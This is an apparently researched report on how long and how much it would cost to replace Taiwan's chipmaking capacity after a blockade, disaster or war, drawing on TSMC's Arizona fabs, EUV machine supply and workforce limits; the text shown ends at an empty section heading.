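# How long it would take, and what it would cost, to replace Taiwan's chipmaking capacity after a disruption

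## What would have to be replaced, and what estimates exist?

Factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including most of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these advanced chips. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, the island has strong earthquakes, and its power stations run largely on imported fuel. Because these risks could cut off the supply, governments and chip buyers have tried to estimate how long it would take and how much it would cost to build the same capacity elsewhere.

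Published estimates of how long replacement would take range from three years to several decades. The range mostly reflects different assumptions about how much of Taiwan's capacity is lost and whether its engineers and suppliers are lost too, rather than about how fast people can build.

### The basic terms

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a fab first builds transistors on the wafer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into separate dies and tests them, and a packaging plant encloses each die so that it can connect to a device. The industry measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers the fab begins to process each month. This measure doesn't reflect value, so a wafer of Nvidia's newest AI processors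 counts the same as a wafer of simple power controllers.

A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC is the largest. Taiwanese firms pioneered this model in the late 1980s and 1990s, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of US chip companies. Nvidia, Apple and AMD design chips and have foundries make them. Intel and Samsung make their own chips and also take outside orders.

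A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and its name (5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm) is a label, not a measurement. The newest nodes in volume production make up the leading edge, though analysts variously set the cutoff at 10 nm, 7 nm or 16/14 nm. Leading-edge production needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the chip's patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. BCG and SIA count about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers in each one. EUV was first demonstrated in 1986 but did not reach production fabs until 2018.

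AI accelerators, the processors built to train and run AI models, also need advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory closely together in one finished part. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, by the New York Times reporter Mickle, describes a visit that Nvidia's chief executive made to Phoenix in October 2025 to celebrate the company's first AI chip made in the United States. The chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Replacing only Taiwan's wafer production would leave the same need for packaging unmet.

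### Taiwan's share, and of what

Taiwan's often-cited 90 percent share refers to leading-edge chipmaking capacity. BCG and SIA found that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. Taiwan had 20 percent of the world's total chipmaking capacity that year. Logic below 10 nm took up only 2 percent of the world's wafer capacity, so about nine in ten of the wafers that Taiwan could process were for older or simpler chips.

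Recent estimates of Taiwan's share of leading-edge chipmaking are similar. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Taiwan at over 90 percent of advanced-node capacity, and Mickle gives 90 percent of high-end chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a figure of 97 percent in January 2026, slightly above industry estimates.

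Estimates of Taiwan's share differ. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up report from BCG and SIA, gives Taiwan 69 percent of logic capacity below 10 nm in 2022 and South Korea 31 percent. Samsung's expansion alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 92 to 69 percent in three years, so the counting method probably changed too. With the cut-off at 16/14 nm, Taiwan's share is lower still, at 66 percent in 2024, according to *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) by the market researcher TrendForce.

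Taiwan's lead is smaller on broader measures. It held 46 percent of foundry capacity at all nodes in 2023, according to TrendForce figures in Semiconductor Digest, and about 18 percent of all chipmaking capacity in 2022, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030* reports that the consultancy Yole Group expects China to overtake Taiwan in total foundry capacity by 2030. The 72.5 percent in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) is one company's market share rather than Taiwan's, and it leaves out the chips that Intel and Samsung make for themselves.

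The leading-edge share is the relevant measure for AI compute. The cost of replacing Taiwan's capacity depends on whether the estimate covers only leading-edge chips, which would mean replacing a few dozen very expensive production lines, or all chips, which would mean replacing roughly a fifth of the world's chipmaking industry.

### Three things "disruption" can mean

A blockade or a power failure could stop Taiwan's chips from reaching customers while leaving every fab intact. Smaller disruptions have already affected supply. An earthquake in September 1999 cut power for six days to Hsinchu Science Park, the center of the industry, and memory-chip prices tripled. In December 2020, a one-hour outage at a single Taiwanese memory fab affected 10 percent of the world's supply of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger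 warning* (2026) reports that the economics ministry rejected former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger's warning that a cut in Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the global economy. After a blockade or power failure, the shortage would last as long as the stoppage plus the time to restart, minus the time buyers could rely on chips in stock. New fabs abroad would help only if the stoppage lasted longer than it took to build them.

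Physical damage is worse, though repairable. Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut several fabs for several months. A strike on Hsinchu's science park could do far more harm, since the park accounts for around 60 percent of Taiwan's semiconductor output by value, as Patel and colleagues note. TSMC would still have its other sites, its engineers and most of its suppliers within a few hours' drive. Much of the production of Nvidia's largest processors, for example, is in Tainan, at the other end of the island. Owners would rebuild in place and would need to replace only what the attack had destroyed.

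Taiwan's chipmaking capacity would need full replacement only if it were permanently lost. War could destroy the fabs, or one side could wreck them to keep the other from using them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues against wrecking them as a policy. A lasting Chinese seizure would probably also end supply to customers elsewhere, even if the buildings were undamaged, because the fabs depend on foreign companies for machines, parts and materials.

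### Three years and $350 billion

The most cited estimate of replacement comes from two sentences in BCG and SIA's 2021 report. According to the report, a complete disruption lasting one year would cost Taiwanese foundries $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices $490 billion. If the disruption became permanent, replacing the foundries could take "a minimum of three years and $350 billion of investment".

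This estimate is a minimum, though people often quote it as a forecast. It assumes that the capacity is lost permanently, so it is the wrong figure for a blockade. The paper calls the effort required "unprecedented". The estimate covers all the Taiwanese foundries, including the older nodes that make up most of their wafers, so it is not the cost of replacing leading-edge capacity alone.

The three-year minimum is the weaker part of the estimate. Elsewhere in the report, BCG and SIA say that a single fab typically takes two to four years to build and bring into commercial production. Replacing Taiwan's whole foundry industry in three years would therefore require builders to start nearly all the fabs at once, with none of them waiting for machines, construction crews or trained staff. In 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues, writing for the same two organizations, said that lead times for single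 projects could be "upwards of five years in some cases".

BCG and SIA don't explain how they calculated the $350 billion where they state it, but the figure can be roughly reconstructed from another of their scenarios, in which every major region builds enough capacity to meet its own demand at 2019 levels. That would take new capacity equal to 40 percent of the world total, and they estimate that the manufacturing part (fabs and packaging plants) would cost $755 billion to $785 billion. Scaling this down to Taiwan's 20 percent gives about $385 billion, or a little over $300 billion without Taiwan's memory fabs, which are not foundries. The published figure falls between the two, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that BCG and SIA applied an average price for capacity of all kinds to Taiwan, whose most valuable capacity costs much more than average.

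The estimate is also out of date because it is sized to the industry of 2019. The $42 billion was a year's revenue for all Taiwanese foundries. *全球晶圓代工產值再創新高* (童, 2026) cites TrendForce's figure of $53.49 billion in revenue for the world's ten largest foundries in the second quarter of 2026 alone. TSMC's 72.5 percent share would put its revenue near $39 billion for those three months. Higher prices explain part of the rise, so the replacement cost may not have grown in proportion.

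### The other estimates are mostly assertions

Scott Huang, a researcher at the bureau that runs Hsinchu Science Park, also gave a figure of three years. He said that if one Chinese missile hit a key manufacturing center there, it would probably be impossible to get a new iPhone for that long. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* reports the remark but includes no calculation to support it. Huang's figure doesn't confirm the BCG and SIA estimate, because he was talking about damage to one site and its effect on one product. The same article also gives no basis for its estimate that US independence from Taiwanese and Chinese chips is at least 20 years away.

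At the other extreme, Patel and colleagues write that "restoring advanced logic capabilities from zero would take decades." They show no model for this either, and the estimate assumes a start from zero, which is not where the loss of Taiwan would leave the world. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC's first, which it forecasts for the third. ASML's factories are in Europe, and TSMC already runs a fab in Arizona.

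The same SemiAnalysis article also contains some of the best evidence for a very long recovery. About 87 percent of TSMC's 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, and a senior executive there attributes the company's success to an ecosystem in which it can get anything it needs within an hour. A war that killed or trapped TSMC's engineers and closed their suppliers would force others to relearn much of what TSMC knows, and Intel's and Samsung's products don't show that either company could match TSMC's volume. If several thousand experienced people got out, however, "decades" would look much too long. The estimate may therefore depend more on what happens to the workforce than on what happens to the buildings.

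Between these extremes, IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* estimates that one advanced fab would take three to five years and cost upwards of $20 billion, provided that labor, materials and equipment are available. The Council on Foreign Relations says only that replacing lost capacity "would take years." The most recent estimate for a large site is from October 2026, when a veteran analyst judged that Elon Musk's reported plan for a massive fab complex in Texas would need five to ten years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026). That is one person's judgment about a newcomer to the business in peacetime, but it covers a whole complex rather than a single building.

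The more detailed studies have concentrated on economic damage rather than rebuilding time. A confidential 2022 study that SIA commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey, which Mickle's newspaper obtained, estimated that US output would fall 11 percent and China's 16 percent if the supply of chips from Taiwan stopped. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a conflict would cost the world more than $10 trillion.

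### The peacetime pace

Projections of how fast chipmaking is already moving to the United States are better supported, because analysts can base them on actual projects. The US CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidize domestic plants and added a 25 percent tax credit for chipmaking investment, which Congress has since raised to 35 percent. In 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues projected that the US share of logic capacity below 10 nm would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032, when Taiwan would still have 47 percent.

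They also projected $646 billion of investment in US wafer fabrication between 2024 and 2032. That sum covers memory and older chips too, so it isn't the cost of the 28 percent alone. US capacity for all chip types would triple, from about 1.1 million to 3.4 million wafer starts per month. The increase of 2.3 million is slightly more than Taiwan's total capacity in 2022, which was about 2 million, calculated from the same report's figures. So the industry's own trade body expected the United States, with large subsidies and no emergency, to take ten years to add roughly as much wafer capacity as Taiwan had in 2022, for a different mix of chips.

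Other forecasters give US shares between 10 and 28 percent, mostly for 2030.

| Source | Date | US share | Taiwan's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | May 2024 | 28% in 2032 | 47% | Logic capacity below 10 nm |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | May 2024 | 14% in 2032 | 17% | All chipmaking capacity |
| Commerce Department aim, in Mickle | Biden administration | 20% in 2030 | not given | Advanced chips |
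| TrendForce | March 2025 | 22% in 2030 | 58% | Advanced capacity |
| TrendForce, later forecast | December 2025 | 28% in 2030 | 55% | Advanced capacity |
| SEMI, in Mickle | February 2026 | 10% in 2030 | not given | All chip production |

The two TrendForce rows come from TrendForce's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) and from SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The later one has the United States reaching 28 percent two years before SIA does, but the two figures may not be comparable. TrendForce usually counts capacity at 16/14 nm and below, where the United States already had 10 percent in 2024, while SIA counts only capacity below 10 nm, where the United States started with none. TrendForce has also pushed back its forecast for the fall in Taiwan's share. In May 2024 it expected the share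 to drop to 55 percent by 2027, but by December 2025 it didn't expect that until 2030.

Different denominators explain most, but not all, of the gap between 28 percent and the 10 percent from SEMI, the global chip industry association. SEMI expects $200 billion of US spending through 2030 to raise US capacity by half, which would leave the country's share about where it was in 2020 because Taiwan, China and others are also building. In July 2025, SIA was still projecting that US capacity would triple by 2032, according to EMSNow's *SIA 2025 State of the Industry Report* (2025). For both projections to be right, US capacity would have to double in the two years after 2030, unless much of the growth came before SEMI's starting point. SEMI's number looks safer. SemiMedia also reports a forecast from the research firm IDC that US foundry capacity will grow 8.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2029,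 or about 38 percent in total.

In *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, SIA's research director, LaRocca (2026), counts more than $770 billion in announced investment across 160 US projects since 2020, up from a little over $500 billion a year earlier. But the Congressional Research Service reports that Intel has delayed the opening of its first Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, and Micron that of its first New York fab from 2028 to late 2030. TSMC, by contrast, has brought its second Arizona fab forward, citing demand for AI chips.

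The Congressional Research Service lists late federal money, too few skilled workers, too few customers and environmental review as causes of delay. After the loss of Taiwan, chipmakers elsewhere would not lack customers, and governments could quickly find money and waive reviews. The shortage of people who can install equipment in a fab would remain, and would get worse with every additional site. The peacetime projections are therefore a poor guide to the fastest possible rebuilding, but they show how much capacity might already exist outside Taiwan when a disruption came. That capacity is also uncertain, because the 35 percent tax credit covers only fabs that begin construction before December 31, 2026, and the companies with CHIPS Act awards expect to finish the last of their projects in October 2033.

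## What do TSMC's Arizona fabs show about time and cost?

TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, is the best available test of those estimates because the company had to build there from scratch. Its first fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production. TSMC doesn't plan to complete either of the next two faster, though it attributed the second fab's delay partly to customer demand. The planned investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion since 2020, mostly because TSMC kept adding fabs.

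### From permit to full output

Before construction starts, the owner designs the fab and obtains permits, including one for air pollution. Contractors then build the shell on foundations stiff enough to protect the machines from vibration. Inside, they build the cleanroom, where constantly filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and install piping for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. In the next stage, called tool move-in, suppliers deliver the production machines, and specialists level, connect and test each one.

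Once a fab's machines are working, it still has to go through process qualification before it can sell chips. Engineers run test wafers and adjust the line until enough of the chips work. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over roughly three months, so the full effect of a change can take that long to appear. Each customer then has to qualify its own designs on the new line. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), by the news site GeekRadar, points out that buyers therefore can't tell much from a finished building about how many chips are ready to ship.

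The last stage is the ramp, when the owner adds machines and raises output. Companies usually announce "volume production" near the start of the ramp, so a fab in volume production may still be far from full output.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* in April 2026 that a new fab generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. A single fab therefore takes three to five years to reach full output. The low end of that range, three years, is the same as BCG and SIA's minimum for replacing all of Taiwan's foundries.

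Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to enter the business, and had an interest in making it sound difficult. But Wei also gave the same two to three years as the reason TSMC itself couldn't meet demand sooner. The rule also assumes that the manufacturing process already exists. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop a new node such as A14, the generation after 2 nm, then build the capacity and ramp it up.

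### Planned and actual dates

| Arizona project | Construction began | Target for volume production, as it changed | Months from start of construction to volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | April 2021 | 2024; then 2025; reached in the fourth quarter of 2024 | 42 to 44 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | By December 2022 | 2026; then 2027 or 2028; then 2028; then second half of 2027; now third quarter of 2027 | At least 55 to 57, if on target |
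| Third fab (2 nm and its successor A16) | April 2025 | End of the decade | Up to 68, if that means December 2030 |
| Fourth fab | Early work by April 2026 | None published | Unknown |
| Fifth fab | December 4, 2026 | None published | Unknown |

The first fab's reputation for lateness is only partly deserved, because it missed its planned date by less than a year, if at all. In its original announcement, TSMC (2020) planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then the chairman, said production would slip to 2025 because too few workers had the skills to install equipment in a fab. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024.

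The later stages took more than half of the first fab's schedule. According to TSMC (2022), the first machines had arrived by December 2022, about 20 months after groundbreaking. TSMC then needed 22 to 24 months to install the equipment, qualify the process and begin volume production. An emergency program that only built the shells faster would not have shortened those later stages.

Even if TSMC meets its current target, the second fab will have taken about a year longer than the first. When TSMC celebrated those first machines, it had already begun building the second fab and expected production in 2026. It later delayed the date to 2028. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC had moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to speed up. By October it was moving in machines and aiming for the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's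 *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of that month's earnings call.

There is some sign that TSMC has learned to complete the later stages faster. Its schedule has the second fab's structure finished in 2025. If the first machines arrived at the start of 2026, the fab would reach volume production 18 to 20 months later, compared with 22 to 24 months for the first fab. The gain would be larger if the machines arrived later in the year. Wei said in April that TSMC had gained a lot of experience in Arizona and was much more confident than a year earlier. But the improvement is unconfirmed because the second fab hasn't yet made a chip for sale.

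The third fab would be a better test because TSMC started it when demand was strong. At the first fab's pace, it would reach volume production in the last quarter of 2028, well before the published target. Under Wei's rule, the fifth fab would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. These dates are extrapolations, and Wei told analysts in July that the schedule for the newest investment would depend on the market.

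These dates also show how long it takes to copy a process that already works. TSMC began 3 nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will get it almost five years later. High-volume 2 nm production began in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025. Wei said in April that TSMC gives its newest node priority on land in Taiwan because the early increase in production requires close contact with the research teams there. If Taiwan were lost, companies building fabs elsewhere could not count on those teams' help.

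### Construction problems and weak demand

The main causes of the first fab's delay were permits, labor and contractors new to the work. Wei has said that every step in Arizona needed a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and that TSMC spent $35 million drawing up 18,000 rules for the project. The shortage of equipment installers that Liu described added to the delay. Neither executive said how many months each problem took up.

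Permits can also speed up a schedule. TSMC had planned to break ground on the third fab later in 2025, but did so on April 29, after getting its air permit. Wei had said that month that the company was talking to the US government about faster approvals, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025).

Demand and subsidies explain more of the second fab's delay. When Liu postponed it in January 2024, the reasons given were customer demand and how much the US government would pay. TSMC was then negotiating for that money, which gave it a motive to link the delay to subsidies. Still, when the company brought the date forward two years later, it attributed the change to its customers. The second fab's 55 to 57 months therefore overstate how long an urgently needed fab with waiting buyers would take. The first fab's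 42 to 44 months are a better guide because its reported problems were mostly practical.

### Taiwan and Japan are faster

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, puts average construction time at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States. Taiwanese crews build one fab after another, work around the clock and wait less for permits. These figures cover only construction, so they aren't directly comparable with timelines that run to volume production, which also include months of qualification.

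TSMC's current plans show a similar home advantage. In October 2026 it decided to add another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn. That is 15 to 20 months from announcement to production, which is shorter than Wei's rule would suggest, so TSMC probably already had a prepared site or part of a building. Even so, in Arizona the company has needed longer than that just to get from the first machines to the first volume output.

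TSMC started production sooner after breaking ground in Japan than in Arizona. The company and its partners broke ground on a fab in Kumamoto in April 2022, a year after Arizona, and crews worked day and night. Volume production began in late 2024, according to a summary of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call by Futu, a Hong Kong brokerage's news service. That took about 32 months, roughly 10 to 12 fewer than in Arizona. Kumamoto was faster partly because it makes chips on older nodes that don't need EUV machines. The second fab planned there will be a fairer comparison because it will use 3 nm technology, with production due in 2028.

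### Yields and output

The first Arizona fab's yields are "comparable" to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. In October 2024, an executive of TSMC's US business said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at similar Taiwanese fabs. TSMC hasn't published the yields, and trial production involves far fewer wafers than full production. The process also refines the 5 nm technology that TSMC had run in Taiwan since 2020, so its engineers had already fixed most of the faults, and many of those engineers went to Arizona to set up the line. The yields are good evidence that an experienced team can transfer a process, but we can infer little from them about what a new team could do alone.

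Published figures for the first fab's actual monthly output conflict. The firmest numbers are TSMC's plans. In 2020 it announced 20,000 wafers a month, and in 2022 it planned more than 600,000 a year for the first two fabs together, or about 50,000 a month. GeekRadar reports that Apple says the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, but converting that number into wafers would require knowing the chips' sizes.

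### From $12 billion to $265 billion

| Date | Total pledge | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Twelve fabs and packaging plants, and a research center |

At the groundbreaking on December 4, 2026, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said that this brought TSMC's total investment in Arizona to $365 billion. TSMC then said that Wei had meant the $100 billion already announced in July and that the total remained $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official repeated the $365 billion figure. This report uses TSMC's figure because the company is making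 the investment.

It is unclear how many wafer-making plants the last $100 billion will buy. The City of Phoenix describes it as four more fabs at 2 nm or beyond. But in July, Wei said "probably" four or more fabs and agreed with an analyst that this included packaging plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) also combines chipmaking and packaging plants in its count of 12 facilities. The number of plants that will make wafers is therefore probably lower than the headlines imply.

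Any real overrun would be easiest to see in the increase from $12 billion to $40 billion, when the number of fabs doubled but the total more than tripled. Planned capacity rose from 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month, so the cost per wafer of monthly capacity rose by a third, from $600,000 to $800,000. Part of that rise reflects the second fab's more expensive 3 nm process. On the harshest assumption, that the second fab should have cost no more than the $12 billion first planned for one, the overrun would be $16 billion, or about 6 percent of the $253 billion increase since 2020.

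Every later increase came with new facilities, but the increases could also include further overruns, because TSMC doesn't publish a cost for each fab. The third fab added $25 billion, and the July 2026 pledge works out at up to $25 billion per facility. A leading-edge fab in Arizona therefore seems to cost more than $20 billion, although only the first is in production and nobody outside TSMC knows its final cost.

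The $265 billion commitment also has no end date. TSMC's record capital budget for 2026, which covers all its sites worldwide, is $60 billion to $64 billion, so the Arizona pledge equals more than four years of spending at that rate. The company also plans to build 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. The City of Phoenix says about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once the announced fabs there are complete.

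### Why US chips don't cost twice as much

According to Exyte's comparison, construction costs for a fab are about twice as high in the United States as in Taiwan. The total cost differs much less, because most of the money goes on machines, which ASML and other suppliers sell at about the same price everywhere.

Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $20 billion, with $5 billion for the building and $15 billion for the machines. If the building costs twice as much in the United States, or $10 billion, and the machines cost the same, the total is $25 billion, only 25 percent more than in Taiwan.

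The difference per wafer is even smaller, because a building lasts longer than the machines inside it. If the owner spreads the cost of the machines over five years and the cost of the building over 20, the Taiwanese fab costs $3 billion a year for machines and $0.25 billion a year for the building. The American fab costs $3 billion and $0.5 billion, which is less than 8 percent more in total, before wages, power and materials.

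These round numbers are illustrative, but outside estimates are similar. TechInsights estimated in 2025 that a wafer processed in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10 percent more than one processed in Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona fab cost AMD between 5 and 20 percent more. Su's figure is the price AMD pays, which includes any premium TSMC charges for a US location, so both figures can be right.

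The comparison works only for a fab running at full capacity. A fab that is still ramping up spreads the cost of its machines and staff over few wafers, and the next fab brings expenses before revenue. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that the profit of TSMC's US subsidiary fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $130 million) in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third, and suggests that profit may not recover until the second fab is producing in 2027.

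The added cost is modest for TSMC as a whole. In October 2026 the company said ramping up its overseas fabs, including those outside the United States, would lower its gross margin for the year by nearly 2 percentage points. On expected sales of about $176 billion, that is roughly $3.5 billion. TSMC expects the effect to grow to 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more US fabs start up. Even with these costs, its gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay for much slower and less efficient fabs than these and still make money.

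## What limits building many fabs at once, and what would the whole cost?

TSMC has been adding fabs in Arizona one after another while its factories in Taiwan kept running. Replacing Taiwan's leading-edge capacity would mean starting roughly 15 to 20 fabs of that size at once, all needing EUV machines, experienced engineers and suppliers. The supply of EUV machines is the easiest of these limits to quantify. If half of ASML's planned output went to replacement fabs, delivering enough machines would take three to four years, and the last ones would need about another year to produce chips for sale. The leading-edge fabs alone would cost roughly $300 billion to $500 billion.

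### EUV machines

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110.

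ASML doesn't expect to meet existing customers' demand for its machines in 2027 or 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Replacement fabs could take the machines that TSMC had ordered for Taiwan, but any additional machines would have to come out of another buyer's order.

Neither company discloses how many of the machines are in Taiwan. *TSMC now reportedly operates over half of global EUVs, weighs high-NA adoption* (Liang and Ke, 2024) reports that TSMC had 56 percent of the world's installed EUV machines in 2023, and that industry sources put TSMC's total at more than 100. That implies about 180 machines worldwide. Adding the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 2025 gives about 270, which fits the 250 to 300 that SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel estimated on a podcast in March 2026.

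If TSMC has kept its 56 percent share, it had 140 to 170 machines at the start of 2026 and will have 175 to 205 by the end. Some of those are in Arizona, and TSMC's share may have slipped. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) reports that South Korea's share of ASML's sales rose from 22 to 45 percent in one quarter, and that Samsung has secured around 20 EUV machines. An estimate of 150 to 200 machines in Taiwan seems reasonable.

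The time needed to replace them is then:

years needed = machines lost ÷ (yearly output × share sent to replacement fabs)

| Share sent to replacement fabs | Years at the 2026 rate (65 a year) | Years if ASML expands as planned (85 in the first year, then 110) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.2 to 12.3 | 5.7 to 7.5 |
| 50% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| 75% | 3.1 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 2.7 |

The share of ASML's output that goes to replacement fabs matters as much as the output itself. Half is a natural starting point, because replacement fabs would get roughly that much if they took TSMC's place in the queue. Giving them much more would make memory manufacturers wait. Those manufacturers account for 40 percent of the orders on ASML's books, according to the German news site Heise's *Lithography systems*. Making them wait would make some sense, since memory for AI accelerators is of little use without the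 processors, but South Korea's government would probably object.

The formula treats all machines as equal, which makes the wait look somewhat too long. Patel says EUV machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models, so fewer new ones could do the work of the old fleet. But the formula also leaves out the time between the delivery of a lithography machine and the sale of chips, which Heise puts at more than a year for a new production line.

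Patel argued in March that the limit on ASML's output was very firm. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and another module comes from Connecticut. Each machine also needs about 18 mirrors, which come mainly from the German optics company Zeiss, where probably fewer than a thousand specialists work on them. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, then rebuilds and tests it, which takes many months. Patel concluded that even a very aggressive expansion would raise output to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030.

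Four months later ASML was considering 110 for 2028. It told analysts that the expansion would need no new cleanrooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By October it was looking for ways to exceed 110. ASML can therefore raise the limit when customers want more, but not quickly. Going from 65 to 110 would still take two years, even with the whole industry already pushing for it.

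### People

With 87 percent of its staff in Taiwan, TSMC has only about 11,000 people in the rest of the world, including China.

Patel and colleagues count five construction partners on TSMC's Arizona project, three of them from Taiwan. TSMC puts each engineering job out to tender and coordinates the contractors itself, whereas its competitors pay one general contractor to deliver a finished fab. TSMC's method works because it has spent a decade building fabs with the same firms, so a company without those relationships couldn't simply copy it.

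Engineers who can start up a new site are also scarce. When rumors of a TSMC fab in the United Arab Emirates spread in 2025, the same analysts thought the project might have affected the Arizona schedule, because only so many Taiwanese engineers were available to get a foreign fab running. If a second foreign site might have strained that group, 15 at once would be far more than they could staff.

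TSMC struggled with its first American fab even though it could call on its entire Taiwanese workforce. In 1996 the company decided to build WaferTech in Washington State with three of its customers, a project its founder, Morris Chang, later called "a series of ugly surprises". Nearly every cost exceeded the estimates, and relations between the site and headquarters became strained. It took four years to get operations back to normal, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan.

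Evacuating engineers from Taiwan would therefore help a great deal, probably more than any subsidy could, but it would not remove the equipment limit. When asked about an airlift, Patel said the know-how would survive but rebuilding the capacity in Arizona or elsewhere would still take a long time.

### Suppliers and packaging

Hsinchu Science Park alone has at least 189 chip-related companies, and no two TSMC fabs in Taiwan are more than three hours apart by car. Most of TSMC's direct suppliers have factories on the island, so help is close by when a part fails or a batch of chemicals is defective.

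Arizona has much less of this. Patel and colleagues report that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers hadn't set up there by late 2025, so the fab still relied on Asia. They also report that TSMC, which runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, buys gas in Arizona from the industrial gas company Linde, and that an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and spoiled wafers worth millions of dollars. The outage may account for part of the collapse in the Arizona subsidiary's profit in the third quarter of 2025, though TSMC hasn't given details. A crash program would open many such new supplier plants at once.

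Much of the supply chain would survive, however. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that foundries get lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, specialty chemicals and photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings on wafers) from Japan, and design software from the United States, South Korea and Europe. But Patel notes that chipmaking machines contain many chips from Taiwan, so losing that supply could slow production of the machines needed to replace Taiwan's fabs. Those chips aren't especially advanced, and other foundries could probably make most of them if governments gave the orders priority.

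Packaging would be an early problem. TSMC has begun building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, where it aims to offer CoWoS, its main method of joining processors to memory, by 2029, according to the investor news item *TSMC Delays High-NA EUV Adoption Until 2029, Opens Arizona Packaging Plant*. If Taiwan were lost before then, another company would have to package the AI processors made at the Arizona fab. Intel does this kind of work, but customers would have to adapt their products to its methods.

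Packaging is unlikely to determine how long the whole recovery takes, though. A shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity held back AI chips a few years ago, and the industry got past it fairly quickly because, as Patel says, packaging is much simpler than making the chips.

### Who else could build

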